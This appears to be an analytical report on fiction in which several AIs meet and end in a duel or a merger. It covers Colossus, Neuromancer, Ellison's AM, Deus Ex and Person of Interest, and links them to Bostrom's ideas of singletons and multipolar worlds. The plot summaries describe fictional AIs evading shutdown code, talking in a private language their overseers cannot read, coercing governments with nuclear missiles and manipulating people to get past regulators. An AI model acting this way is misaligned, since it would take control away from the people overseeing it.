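# Rival and merging AIs in fiction: why stories with several systems end in a duel or a fusion

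## What counts as a story with several AIs?

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* is a 1970 American film about a supercomputer that runs the nuclear defences of the United States. Soon after its makers switch it on, it displays an unexpected message, "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction Colossus and Guardian* (2024) gives the line with the word "WARN" before it and coordinates in the Soviet Union after it. The other system is Guardian, a similar Soviet machine, and the two merge before the film ends.

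Many stories put two or more artificial intelligences in one world, and many of the best known end with only one left. Colossus and Guardian merge, while in the television series *Person of Interest* one surveillance AI defeats the other. It is unclear why writers keep choosing this ending, because a plot with two machines doesn't seem to require it. Countries and firms live alongside rivals for generations without destroying them or merging with them. Several companies and governments now run their own AI systems, which raises the question of whether real systems would also end in defeat or merger.

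Any answer depends on how one counts.

### The terms and the test

In this report, an AI system is an artificial agent with its own maker, aims or controller. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about a goal, so a chess program is a limited agent, but a pocket calculator isn't one.

The "or" in that definition matters. Colossus and Guardian have nearly the same job, and an engineer who saw only their specifications might take them for two units of one product. But one guards America against the Soviet Union and the other guards the Soviet Union against America, and each answers to its own government. A separate maker is usually good evidence of a separate aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, supplies a reason: a developer who gives an AI some goal other than the developer's own is paying for work that partly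 serves somebody else. A lone developer would therefore build one AI, or several with identical goals, while different developers would naturally end up with different goals. (He is listing the assumptions behind an argument that he finds shaky, so this is not quite his own view, but the incentive looks real enough.)

A *duel* is a plot in which two AI systems, or camps led by them, fight until one side destroys or subdues the other. A *fusion* is a plot in which two or more AI systems become one agent, by agreement, by somebody's design or because one absorbs the rest. *Lasting plurality* is an ending in which several AI systems still exist and compete, trade or cooperate.

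We sort stories by counting the agents with separate aims at the start and at the end, then looking at how the number changed.

| Agents at the start | Agents at the end | What happened | Kind of story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | One | One side beat the others | Duel with a victor |
| Two or more | One | The systems joined | Fusion |
| Two or more | None | The systems destroyed each other | Duel without a victor |
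| Two or more | Two or more | The systems stayed separate and in contact | Lasting plurality |
| One | One | The number never changed | Not a story with several AIs |

"The start" must mean the point at which the plot has introduced all its systems, which may be well after the first page. *Colossus* opens with one computer, and the famous message raises the count to two. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, Colossus develops ambitions only after it has detected Guardian, which is another reason not to count too early. The end is the last page or scene, and a sequel gets its own count.

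The main difficulty is deciding how the number of AIs changed. An AI that loses but survives as a prisoner or a tool no longer counts, even though its machine still runs, because it no longer acts on its own aims. Absorption is harder to classify because from outside it looks like losing a duel. The story is a fusion if the absorbed AI's memories, abilities or aims go on working inside the survivor, even if the takeover was hostile. It is a duel if the survivor takes over only the loser's hardware and power supply.

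Some plots mix the kinds, so the label depends on the ending. If a story starts with three systems, one dies, and the other two carry on trading, it contains a duel but counts as lasting plurality. A story in which one AI flies off into space for good doesn't fit any kind very well, because two agents are left but they no longer have anything to do with each other.

### One mind in many bodies

The number of bodies is a poor guide to the number of agents. A robot army under one central computer is a single agent. So is a program that runs on a thousand servers, provided that every copy works for the same outcome and has no preference about which copy sees it. Losing one server only reduces that agent's capacity.

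Even two AIs with identical code can have different goals. If each copy's goal is its own survival, the two will conflict when there is enough power for only one. Colossus and Guardian are in the same position, with aims that look the same in a specification but conflict in practice.

Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do nearly any human job. Such software is easy to copy, and the copies can diverge and deal with each other as separate parties. But Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A superorganism counts as one agent however many members it has, while copies that have diverged count as several, so the number of agents in a story about them grows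 from one. If any copy in a novel would fight the others rather than let them delete it for the common goal, the group contains at least two agents.

These plots depend on whether the AIs are distinct or copies of one another. A duel between copies that share every aim has no stakes, because the same aim wins either way, and a fusion between them changes only their wiring. Copies are also no use as a check on one another. Bostrom points out that AIs built from the same template, or slight modifications of it, might all contain the same flaw in whatever is supposed to keep them under control, in which case they would all fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time.

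### A worked case: Fredric Brown's "Answer"

Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story of fewer than 300 words, shows both how the test works and where it is hard to apply. It was first published in *Angels and Spaceships* (E. P. Dutton, September 1954), according to Telltale Books' *Answer*.

Dwar Ev solders the final connection and throws a switch that links the computing machines of all ninety-six billion populated planets into one calculator with the knowledge of all the galaxies. Dwar Reyn asks the first question, whether there is a God, which no single machine has been able to answer. The calculator immediately replies, "Yes, now there is a God." Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

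At the end there is clearly one machine, and it has at least one aim, because it defends the connection that made it.

It is harder to count the AIs at the start. Brown never shows any of the separate machines wanting anything. They store knowledge and take questions, which puts them nearer to the pocket calculator than to the chess program. A strict reader therefore counts no agents at the start and one at the end, which makes "Answer" a story about the birth of an AI rather than a fusion. A more generous reader counts billions of systems by maker and controller, since the machines presumably had different builders and operators on different planets, and so treats the story as a very large fusion by design. Brown gives this reading a little support, because Dwar Reyn's question only makes sense if people had been putting it to the machines one at a time.

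The generous reading is probably more useful, because linking the machines is the entire plot and the number of independent computers does fall to one. Still, the fusion is thin, since no machine agrees to the link or resists it, and it is impossible to say what any of them gave up by joining. Brown's machines were never rivals, so the story lacks everything that would make a merger between rivals interesting, such as why they would want it and what terms they would accept.

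A label also describes only part of a story. In an afterword to a reprint of Brown's *Answer*, the editor Jim Baen recalled that he first took it for the same story as "The Last Question", Isaac Asimov's tale of a computer that outlasts the universe. He then decided that it "wasn't anything like the same story" and merely had the same plot. Sorting stories by the number of agents groups them by plot, so two works in the same row of the table may have nothing else in common.

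### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The god in "Answer" is a singleton, in the sense used in the literature on the future of AI. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, takes the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his account, such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allotment of territory. Brown's machine stops a threat to its existence with one bolt of lightning, but the reader has to assume that it controls everything else.

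Bostrom's idea of a singleton covers much more than a ruling computer. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could be one. He also allows for a singleton with no central office. For example, followers of a moral code might be required to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor each other well enough, the rest benefit from adopting it too. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, the code and its followers make up a singleton. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and might contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals.

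Having one AI system left is different from having a singleton, and a story can have either without the other. If a novel closes with a hundred AI systems, each busy with its own projects under a code they all enforce, it ends in lasting plurality by the count of agents, but Bostrom would call that world a singleton. If a film ends with one AI destroying its only rival while the army keeps a working off switch for the winner, one AI system is left, but there is no singleton because the army can still threaten its existence. Bostrom also lets several singletons exist at once if they are too far apart to affect each other, which fits fairly well the plot where one AI leaves for another part of the universe.

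The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several powerful agents coexist and none can impose its will on all the others. Bostrom mentions the term briefly in his 2005 note, when he warns about the downsides of creating a singleton by force in "a multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers". In his 2017 paper, he describes such a world more fully, as one with many AIs that each have a different goal and cannot seize control alone or in a coalition. Because of the coalition condition, five equally strong AIs do not make a stable multipolar world if three of them can join forces against the other two and then rule as a bloc.

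"Multipolar" also has a narrower sense. Leo and Pablo (2021), in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on polarity, explain that international relations scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two or more than two centres of power, but that people also use "multipolar" for any system with more than one. The wider sense suits fiction better, since so many of these stories have exactly two machines. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, also uses the wider sense, describing a multipolar scenario as one where no single agent takes over the world. It adds that predicting a world run by a singleton mostly requires knowing what the singleton wants, while predicting a multipolar world also requires knowing how the agents interact.

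Beren (2026) describes the same contrast in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. Under AI monotheism, one artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, controls everything. Under AI polytheism, several exist in a more or less stable balance. Beren calls the exercise highly speculative, and people who think about the question disagree on which outcome is more likely. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that life originating on Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He pointed to the historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, though he called the question open. According to *Superintelligence 17*, the economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

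### Where the count ends up

A duel with a victor and a fusion both reduce several AI systems to one. They differ in whose aims survive. After a duel, the loser's aims are gone or powerless, while a fusion may keep something of both sides' aims, depending on the terms. Mutual destruction leaves no AI system and returns control of the world to any people who survive.

How many AIs remain at the end of a story may matter more to the human characters than whether the others were destroyed or absorbed. Bostrom notes that when one state among many goes bad, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and reformers may take better-run neighbours as a model. None of this works against a bad singleton, a single power that controls the whole world, because no independent state is left outside it. If the surviving AI is that powerful, people who dislike it have no rival to turn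 to, whether it killed its competitor or merged with it. Bostrom also uses the absence of rivals to argue in favour of a singleton, since it would end arms races.

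## How do two AIs become one in fiction?

Two AIs can merge by agreement, by design or by absorption, and writers are often vague about which they mean. It helps to ask who wants the merger in each story, what makes it possible, whose aims survive and what people lose.

### Colossus and Guardian

The film about Colossus follows *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a British writer and former naval officer. In both, Charles Forbin leads the team that builds the machine, and the president then gives it permanent control of the nuclear arsenal. The president praises it for having no emotions, which means it can't start a war in anger. Nobody can switch it off, and the 1967 Kirkus review of the novel quotes the line that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it is running. Pynadath (2007), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, half-jokingly explains the missing switch by comparing Colossus with HAL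 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL came from a space programme, and an astronaut could shut down its higher functions, whereas Colossus came from a defence programme whose engineers locked everybody out because they were worried about Soviet saboteurs.

Colossus asks to talk to Guardian soon after detecting it, and Guardian makes the same request to its own makers. In its description of the novel, the publisher Hachette Australia repeats "asks" for emphasis, because Forbin's computer shouldn't be able to ask for anything. Forbin agrees anyway. According to the synopsis in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, each government allows the connection after taking precautions to protect its secrets. The Americans also hope to learn what the Soviet machine can do.

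The conversation between Colossus and the Soviet machine, Guardian, starts with the multiplication table. Polster and Ross transcribe the scene, which comes about 27 minutes into the film, in *Colossus-the Forben Project (1970)*. At first only Colossus transmits, and Forbin jokes that it must be sending Guardian back to school. Colossus gets from multiplication to calculus in less than an hour, and then to mathematics that Forbin can't follow. Guardian begins to reply around then. A few hours later, the scientists have found a new statement of gravitation in the printout.

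Forbin is more excited than alarmed because his team can go over that printout line by line, and he thinks it may become new knowledge for mankind. Then the machines develop a code that only they understand, which an essay on the film, also titled *Colossus*, calls an "intersystem language". After that, no human can tell what the machines are discussing, or whether they are settling the terms of a merger.

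Colossus sits inside one mountain, while Guardian has a decentralised layout. Pynadath remarks that this difference might seem an obstacle even to communication, and that mathematics gives the machines a way round it. But a common language lets two agents talk without making them one agent. The plot is weak here because the film goes from the conversation to the announcement of a merger without showing how one leads to the other.

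Before that announcement, the two governments fear that the computers are trading military secrets, and they agree to cut the line. They assume that each machine is still loyal to its own country and might give something away by mistake, but by this point that loyalty seems to be gone.

Both machines demand the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. The machines are trying to force the leaders to restore the link, not to hurt each other, though the exchange resembles the start of a duel. In the novel, both refuse to shoot the missiles down until the leaders reconnect them, so the threat depends partly on each machine withholding protection from its own country.

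In the film, the Americans reconnect their side and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets do not reconnect theirs, according to the plot account in *Overview — Colossus* (2019), and the American missile destroys an oil field and a nearby town. To cover up what happened, the American government announces that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviet government blames a meteorite.

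After the link is restored, nobody interferes with the conversation again. Colossus designs a voice synthesizer and uses it to announce that it has fused with Guardian. It also orders both countries to aim their missiles at the nations it doesn't yet control.

The novel and the film follow the same sequence up to this point, and differ mainly in who dies and where.

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
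|---|---|---|
| Setting | The United States of North America in the 1990s | The United States during the Cold War |
| The two missiles | The machines destroy both, but the explosions kill thousands | Colossus stops one, and the other hits the Soviet Union |
| Guardian's chief scientist | Guardian has Soviet agents behead him for "anti-machine activities" | Soviet agents kill him on the machines' orders, because one chief scientist is enough |
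| Punishment for sabotage | Colossus sets off a warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles | Colossus blows up a missile site in each country |
| Site of the next computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete |
| Forbin's answer to the prediction that he will come to love Colossus | "Never!", and then a doubtful "Never?" | "Never!" |

Colossus, the American computer, and Guardian, the Soviet one, probably merge by agreement, since both ask for the link and both use force to get it back. The essay *Colossus* says that the American computer destroys the Soviet one shortly after they merge their data banks, which would make the story closer to a duel, but most descriptions contradict this. The SF Encyclopedia says the two computers end the film in charge as a single entity, EBSCO's entry on the novels says they link themselves into a "supermachine", and Jones's first sequel treats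 Guardian as a part of Colossus.

Still, that impression is understandable. Strange Horizons describes Colossus as bringing the Soviet system "up to speed", which suggests that Guardian was learning from it. The merged machine calls itself Unity at one point in the film, but everyone still calls it Colossus. It also keeps Forbin and has his Soviet counterpart killed, whereas a partnership of equals would presumably have needed both scientists or neither. The best reading is perhaps that the machines agreed to merge with Colossus as the senior partner, but nobody can check this because they negotiated in a language that no human reads.

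The merged machine keeps the aim that the two machines shared but no longer takes either country's side. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it tells the world. In the novel, Colossus punishes the country that built it by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, although it was supposed to deter the Soviets.

People lose control of their weapons, then of nearly everything else. The machine promises an end to famine, overpopulation and disease, and adds, "We can coexist, but only on my terms." The SF Encyclopedia takes the film's message to be the usual one, that it is better to be human and idiotic, even at the risk of nuclear war, than to give up our autonomy to machines.

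In Jones's sequel *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, the machine has kept its promise to abolish war and poverty. It has also banned art and abstract creation and watches everybody all the time, according to Hachette New Zealand's *The Fall of Colossus*. A Sect worships it and a secret Fellowship plots against it. The plotters succeed only because a radio message from Mars gives them a mathematical problem that makes the computer break down.

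The Martians turn out to want half of Earth's oxygen. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), one of the plotters therefore restarts the original Colossus in Colorado, and it negotiates a smaller, slower extraction that both planets can accept. Colossus, best known for merging with its rival, thus settles its last dispute by treaty, and the two parties stay separate. SFE's entry on the author, *Jones, D F*, criticizes the sequels for weakening the first book's warning with complicated plots and "irritated Martians".

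### Wintermute and Neuromancer

Colossus and Guardian have different makers and both want to merge, while the two AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) have the same maker and only one of them wants to merge.

Wintermute and Neuromancer belong to the Tessier-Ashpools, a family of industrialists who take turns being frozen in a villa on a space station. Marie-France Tessier, a founder, planned the family's AI in two halves. Wintermute makes decisions and acts on the outside world, while Neuromancer handles personality and can keep something like a dead person's mind running. Marie-France's daughter 3Jane explains that her mother wanted the machines to make the firm's decisions while the family lived on as parts of a larger being. Marie-France's husband killed her before she could carry out the plan.

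Wintermute and Neuromancer have the same maker and owner, but they count as two systems because their aims conflict. Somebody, most likely Marie-France, gave Wintermute a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer. Neuromancer has no such compulsion, and it has more to lose by the merger because it already has a stable personality, whereas Wintermute has to borrow the faces of people its listeners know.

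Wintermute faces two obstacles. The first is the Turing Registry, an authority that limits how intelligent an AI may become and whose agents will destroy any AI that tries to get round the limit. The second is a lock that requires a person to speak a password at a terminal inside the villa. Wintermute can manipulate people and machines all over the world, but its makers left it unable to know the password, even if somebody tells it.

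Wintermute therefore recruits a crew. It finds Corto, a soldier whose mind has collapsed, and builds a new personality called Armitage on what is left. Armitage hires Case, a hacker who can no longer enter cyberspace, the shared virtual world of computer data, because a former employer damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for a cure and secures Case's loyalty with a slow-acting poison. He also hires Molly, a mercenary with blades under her fingernails. Case must steer a Chinese military virus through Neuromancer's defences while Molly gets into the villa and makes 3Jane say the password.

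The Turing agents catch up with Case on the space station. One of them accuses him of not caring about his own species and compares the job to a pact with a demon. Wintermute kills them. Neuromancer then tries to stop the break-in by trapping Case in a simulated world with a copy of Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend. It invites him to stay, but he refuses. 3Jane eventually says the word, the virus gets through, and Wintermute and Neuromancer merge.

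The merger in *Neuromancer* is planned, but one of the two AIs fights it until the end. Long ago, an engineer gave one AI the need to join and the other no way to refuse. This drive to unite may be the only part of the founder's plan that works, since the family that was supposed to live on inside the new mind is nearly extinct by the last chapter. In *Colossus*, by contrast, the drive to unite is the first thing about the machines that their makers didn't plan.

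It is harder to say whose aims survive. Wintermute wanted only the union, so once it gets that, its aim gives the new mind nothing more to do. Something of Neuromancer also persists, as Case glimpses it in the closing pages, far off in cyberspace, standing with Linda and a copy of himself.

People lose little. The new mind tells Case that it now spans the whole matrix, the worldwide network that cyberspace represents, and that nothing is really different. Case takes his money, finds another girlfriend and goes back to hacking. The Turing authorities lose the most, because their ban has failed and their records have been altered to hide the crime. The new mind shows no interest in ruling anybody. It would rather talk to its own kind, and has found a signal from Alpha Centauri in old recordings. Gibson ends his book with the discovery of another system, which is also what sets off the plot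 of *Colossus*.

Apple TV's *Neuromancer* series will soon bring a version of this merger to television. MacDonald (2026) reported in July, in *Here's our first look at Apple TV's Neuromancer adaptation*, that the series would premiere on 22 January 2027, and the date had not changed by late November. Apple TV will release two of the ten episodes that day and one a week until 19 March, according to tutto.tv's *Neuromancer su Apple TV+ dal 22 gennaio 2027* (2026). The main cast includes Clémence Poésy as Marie-France Tessier, who is dead before the novel begins. A cast list is weak evidence, but her inclusion may mean the series will spend more time than Gibson did on why anyone would build an AI in two halves.

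### The merged mind breaks up

The united mind has broken apart by the first of Gibson's two sequels, *Count Zero* (1986), which takes place seven years later. Hackers have begun to meet what appear to be Haitian voodoo gods in cyberspace, and these turn out to be fragments of the mind that Wintermute and Neuromancer became. The fragments have taken on the gods' personalities because they find this the best way to deal with people.

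One fragment lives in orbit, in computers that once belonged to the Tessier-Ashpools, and assembles small collage boxes like those of the American artist Joseph Cornell. It tells a visitor that it was once everywhere and is now only itself. In *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), set another eight years later, one of the gods briefly explains that there was a single consciousness for a moment, until it met the other mind, near Alpha Centauri. Afterwards, the god says, its centre failed and the pieces scattered. Gibson doesn't explain why the meeting broke it apart.

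The break-up doesn't bring back Wintermute and Neuromancer, and it leaves more pieces than the two that merged. It's debatable whether the pieces are separate agents, because they have different characters but can also act together. In *Count Zero* they pass the secret of a new biological computer chip to a scientist, have him put a version of it into his daughter's brain, and use the collage boxes to draw out Josef Virek, a billionaire who wants to become immortal with the same technology. One of the pieces then kills him. Human conspirators also share a plan while remaining separate agents, so *Count Zero* is best classed as a story of lasting plurality.

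The united mind mostly left people alone, but in the sequels its fragments meddle in human lives and treat the scientist's daughter as equipment while she is still too young to object. Gibson's single mind therefore causes humanity less trouble than the many do, which is the opposite of what *Colossus* might lead readers to expect.

### AM and Helios

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a third world war has become too complicated for people to run. China, Russia and the United States each build an underground computer to manage it, and all three are called AM. The builders keep adding parts until the machines extend through the whole planet. Then AM becomes conscious, links the three machines into one and uses their combined data on killing to wipe out everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. When the story begins, it has been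 torturing them for 109 years.

Ellison covers the merger in a few lines, through a character who is retelling an old story to calm a companion. It isn't clear whether one machine woke and seized the other two or whether all three woke as one. In the 1995 computer game based on the story, the American machine absorbs the Russian and Chinese ones. That is also the more natural reading of the original, because nothing in it suggests that the other two agreed to merge.

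Ellison's AM keeps the purpose that all three machines had, which was to fight a war, but it no longer has a side to fight for. It hates people for giving it a mind and so little to do with it. The merged machine in Jones's *Colossus* also keeps the shared function and drops the national loyalty, but its function is to prevent war. It becomes a tyrant that forbids war, while AM goes on killing until almost nobody is left.

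In the computer game *Deus Ex* (2000), an attempted duel between two AIs ends in fusion. A secret organisation called Majestic 12 builds an AI, Daedalus, to search the world's communications for threats. Daedalus classifies Majestic 12 as a terrorist group and turns against it, so the organisation builds a second AI, Icarus, to deal with Daedalus. The player controls JC Denton, an agent who has changed sides and helps Daedalus get into the military's network. Bob Page, the head of Majestic 12, releases Icarus to stop Daedalus. When the two AIs meet, they become a new one called Helios, which can control communications worldwide.

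No human in the game wants this. Page wanted Icarus to win, and Denton's allies wanted Daedalus to. Helios soon refuses to serve Page, so his aim in building Icarus fails. It intends to govern humanity, and would like to merge with Denton first because it thinks it needs human understanding to govern well. If the player accepts, Denton and Helios rule together as a benevolent dictator. The player can instead kill Page and hand power to an older secret society, or destroy the world's communications hub and send civilisation into a dark age. People lose something large whichever ending the player chooses, but the player decides what they lose. Helios offers competent government without consent, roughly as Colossus did, but here someone can refuse it.

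### Agreement, design and absorption

| Story | Kind of merger | Who wants it | What makes it possible | Whose aims survive | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Agreement, probably | Both machines | A data link and a private language | The shared aim of preventing war | Self-government |
| *Neuromancer* | Design | Wintermute, but not Neuromancer | A human crew and a spoken password | Wintermute's wish to unite, and traces of Neuromancer | Legal control over AI |
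| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | Absorption, probably | AM | Computers that run through the whole planet | The shared function of waging war | Nearly everyone's life |
| *Deus Ex* | Unclear | No human | Access to the same network | A plan to govern that Majestic 12 never intended | Depends on the player |

The word "probably" appears twice in the table because agreement and absorption can look the same from outside. In either case, two machines exchange data for a while and then one voice speaks for both. To tell them apart, an observer would have to know what the weaker machine wanted and whether it could have refused. Only Gibson lets the reader see this, by giving Neuromancer a face and a chance to argue. (Whether systems with different aims would have good reasons to accept a merger is a separate question, which belongs to the theory of bargaining.)

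The kind of merger is also a poor guide to how people will fare. The agreement in *Colossus* produces a tyranny, while the merger that Wintermute forces on Neuromancer leaves most people's lives as they were. Four stories are too few to prove anything, but what the machines controlled beforehand seems to matter more. Colossus, Guardian and AM were running wars or nuclear arsenals before they joined, and people suffer terribly in both stories, whereas Wintermute and Neuromancer were running a family firm.

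Pynadath similarly argues that Colossus, with the world's nuclear weapons, could have done just as well with one simple rule: if somebody doesn't give me what I want, bomb them. On this view, the leap in intelligence after the link hardly matters. The merger still matters because it removes the only rival with a comparable arsenal.

People also do much of the joining. Forbin's team and its Soviet counterpart switch on the transmitter, 3Jane says the password, and Denton lets Daedalus into the network. Ellison's builders supply the hardware, though AM makes the final connection itself. In the other three stories, somebody could have refused at the decisive moment. Forbin and Denton agree because they don't know what the connection will lead to. Case has a better idea, since the Turing agents have told him what they fear, but the poison in his blood pressures him to go ahead.

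## How do AIs fight each other in fiction?

When AIs go to war in fiction, people do most of the fighting. The fullest example is *Person of Interest*, Jonathan Nolan's American television series, which ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. Its two AIs, the Machine and Samaritan, are at war for the last two of its five seasons. For nearly all of that time, they fight through hackers, gunmen, police officers and a young boy, and neither can destroy the other.

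### What the Machine and Samaritan are for

Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds the Machine for the American government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors communications and surveillance cameras to predict terrorist attacks. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch eventually decides that he can't ignore those, so the Machine sends him the social security number of somebody who will soon be involved in a violent crime. Finch can't tell from the number whether that person is the victim or the killer, so he hires John Reese, a former CIA officer, to find out and step in.

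Finch limits the Machine to sending only numbers because he fears what it might become. According to Person of Interest Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, he also wrote a command that makes it delete itself every midnight and restore itself 1.618 seconds later, to keep it from becoming too self-aware. The Machine evades this by inventing a man called Ernest Thornhill and running a company in his name, where employees type its encrypted memories back in.

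The strictest of Finch's limits therefore fails, and in later seasons the Machine's upbringing is its main restraint. In flashbacks to 2003, Finch teaches it chess and warns it not to think of people as pieces it can sacrifice.

Arthur Claypool, an old university friend of Finch's, built Samaritan for the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials shut the project down just as the program became conscious, but Claypool kept a copy in a bank's safe-deposit box. An agent of Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm, poses as the bank manager and steals the copy by swapping the drives for replicas. Decima's director, John Greer, is a former British spy who thinks Samaritan can fix humanity's problems. He gives it none of the limits Finch put on the Machine, and Samaritan is willing to have people killed if it expects them to disrupt law and order. The Machine has a moral code, which Samaritan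 regards as a flaw, and thinks Samaritan should never have existed because it lacks one.

Like Colossus and Guardian, the Machine and Samaritan have nearly the same job. Both watch everybody, predict violence and try to reduce it. They disagree about how much an AI may do to people for their own good.

### How Greer gets Samaritan switched on

Samaritan can't work at full strength until the government gives it access to the NSA's surveillance feeds. Greer buys the help of a congressman, Roger McCourt, with stock tips. The Machine then sends McCourt's number to Finch's team, who work out that it wants them to kill him to prevent later deaths. Finch is horrified, and the team lets McCourt live. Greer soon persuades a senator to allow a 24-hour trial of Samaritan in New York, and uses the trial to hunt for Finch.

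Greer needs an atrocity to get permanent access, so he sets off a bomb in the name of Vigilance, a violent privacy group he secretly created. The authorities respond by turning Samaritan on. When it asks Greer for instructions, he replies, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" Greer is supposed to control Samaritan, but he gives up that role moments after getting it.

Finch's side can't stop the launch, so it prepares to hide. Root, a hacker who speaks for the Machine, smuggles in seven servers that make Samaritan ignore seven people once they are part of its installation. Person of Interest Wiki quotes her explanation, "This was never about winning. It was just about surviving," and lists the seven as Finch, Reese, Root herself, the former government assassin Sameen Shaw and three programmers.

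The long rivalry depends heavily on Samaritan's blind spot. Samaritan can see through almost any camera in the country, and would otherwise presumably have found and killed the whole team in the first episode of the next season.

### Two seasons of secret war

The fourth and fifth seasons have 35 episodes in total, beginning in September 2014. Finch doesn't release the virus that decides the war until the end of the 34th. Until then, the series portrays something close to lasting plurality, with two AIs competing for people, information and institutions in the same cities.

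Samaritan finds gifted recruits by posting a cryptographic puzzle online. It rigs an election for governor, buys useful companies and runs experiments on human behaviour in a small town. Most of its workers don't know what they are working for. Jeff Blackwell, a former convict, takes its jobs for the pay and later kills Root, still knowing little about his employer.

The Machine has fewer resources than Samaritan and recruits more quietly. Its team members live under false identities and talk over a makeshift network of old television antennas that Samaritan can't trace. It sends anonymous text messages to people Finch and Reese once rescued or investigated. By the end of the fifth season, three of them have formed another team in Washington without Reese or Shaw knowing.

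Most episodes are still about one stranger in danger, and the war is often just the cause. In one, Samaritan has a chemist killed to suppress her method of keeping fresh food edible for two years. Finch's team never learns why Samaritan objects to it. They publish the research anyway, partly because Root thinks their best option is to do the opposite of what Samaritan wants, which is a plausible way for rivals to behave when neither can see the other's plans.

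### The two AIs talk

In "The Cold War", an episode from December 2014, Samaritan tries to draw the Machine out of hiding. It eliminates crime in New York for a day, which is more than the Machine has ever managed. When the Machine doesn't respond, Samaritan lets crime rise until the city comes to a halt, and the Machine agrees to a meeting.

In the TV series *Person of Interest*, Root speaks for an AI called the Machine, and a boy called Gabriel speaks for its rival, Samaritan. The two AIs disagree about whether people do better with free will or with firm guidance. The Machine won't back down, and they part knowing that Samaritan will try to destroy it.

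The negotiation is strange because neither side has much to offer. Samaritan has just shown that it can prevent the murders the Machine was built to predict. The Machine could step aside if it cared only about the number of murders, but it also cares how they are prevented, and there is no obvious compromise on that. Neither AI suggests dividing up the territory or agreeing to leave each other's agents alone, as human spies and gangsters have sometimes managed to do.

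After the meeting, Samaritan sets off a stock market crash. Finch's team goes to the stock exchange to install software that will stop it, and Samaritan's agents corner them. In a few seconds, the Machine simulates one escape plan after another and chooses the best it can find, which has about a 2% chance of success. The others get away, but Shaw is shot and captured while holding off the attackers.

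Samaritan uses simulation more cruelly. It puts Shaw through thousands of simulated escapes, hoping she will lead it to the Machine's hiding place. The episode "6,741" is named after the number of the simulation it shows. When Samaritan's agents later capture Finch and Root, the Machine gives up its location to save them rather than sacrifice them as a chess program would sacrifice pieces.

In *Person of Interest*, the Machine turns out to be hidden in the electricity grid. It has copied itself into boxes on utility poles all over the country, and Samaritan burns them out with power surges. Finch saves only a compressed core, in a briefcase full of memory chips. CBS broadcast that episode on 5 May 2015 and renewed the series less than a week later, after declining ratings had delayed its decision. If CBS had cancelled the series, the story would have ended with Samaritan in charge and the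 Machine reduced to that core.

### More than ten billion defeats

Finch rebuilds the Machine from the briefcase on 300 stolen games consoles. In "ShotSeeker", which CBS broadcast on 17 May 2016, he looks for a way to win by putting miniature copies of the two AIs on two laptops and having them fight each other in simulations. The laptops sit inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals so that neither copy can reach a network. SpoilerTV's review of the episode, *Person of Interest* (2016), reports that Root compares the contest to two superintelligences playing chess online.

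The Machine's copy starts losing at once. In TVmaze's *ShotSeeker Recap*, Finch checks the screen throughout the episode and sees it lose each time. By the end, Samaritan's copy has won all of their more than ten billion fights, and Finch says, "I'm afraid we're fighting a war we can't win."

The ten billion defeats give Finch less evidence than they seem to, because when two programs meet repeatedly under the same rules, most of the results repeat the first few thousand. The contests on the laptops also leave out nearly everything that has mattered in the war so far, such as loyal people, locked buildings and power cuts.

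Root suggests recoding the Machine to give it a more defensive stance, but according to TVmaze, Finch refuses because he doesn't want to make it dangerous. He supposes that it could recode itself, since it is far cleverer than he is. His experiment may therefore show only that the Machine loses while he is holding it back.

### The virus and the last copies

After Blackwell shoots Root and the police arrest Finch for treason, Finch changes his mind. He tells Samaritan, through a camera in the police station, that he will abandon the principles he has lived by. The Machine, which has adopted Root's voice, phones him and helps him escape.

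He steals Ice-9, a computer virus strong enough to destroy Samaritan, but it will also destroy the Machine and damage computers all over the world. He carries it into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, where Greer's men catch him before he can activate it.

Greer tells Finch that Samaritan wants to rule the world with the Machine. This is the closest the series comes to a fusion, though his offer sounds more like a partnership of two agents than a single mind. Finch refuses. Greer then realises that only Finch can activate the virus, because it needs a spoken password. He locks himself in a room with Finch and lets Samaritan remove the oxygen. Greer suffocates, and the Machine gets Finch out.

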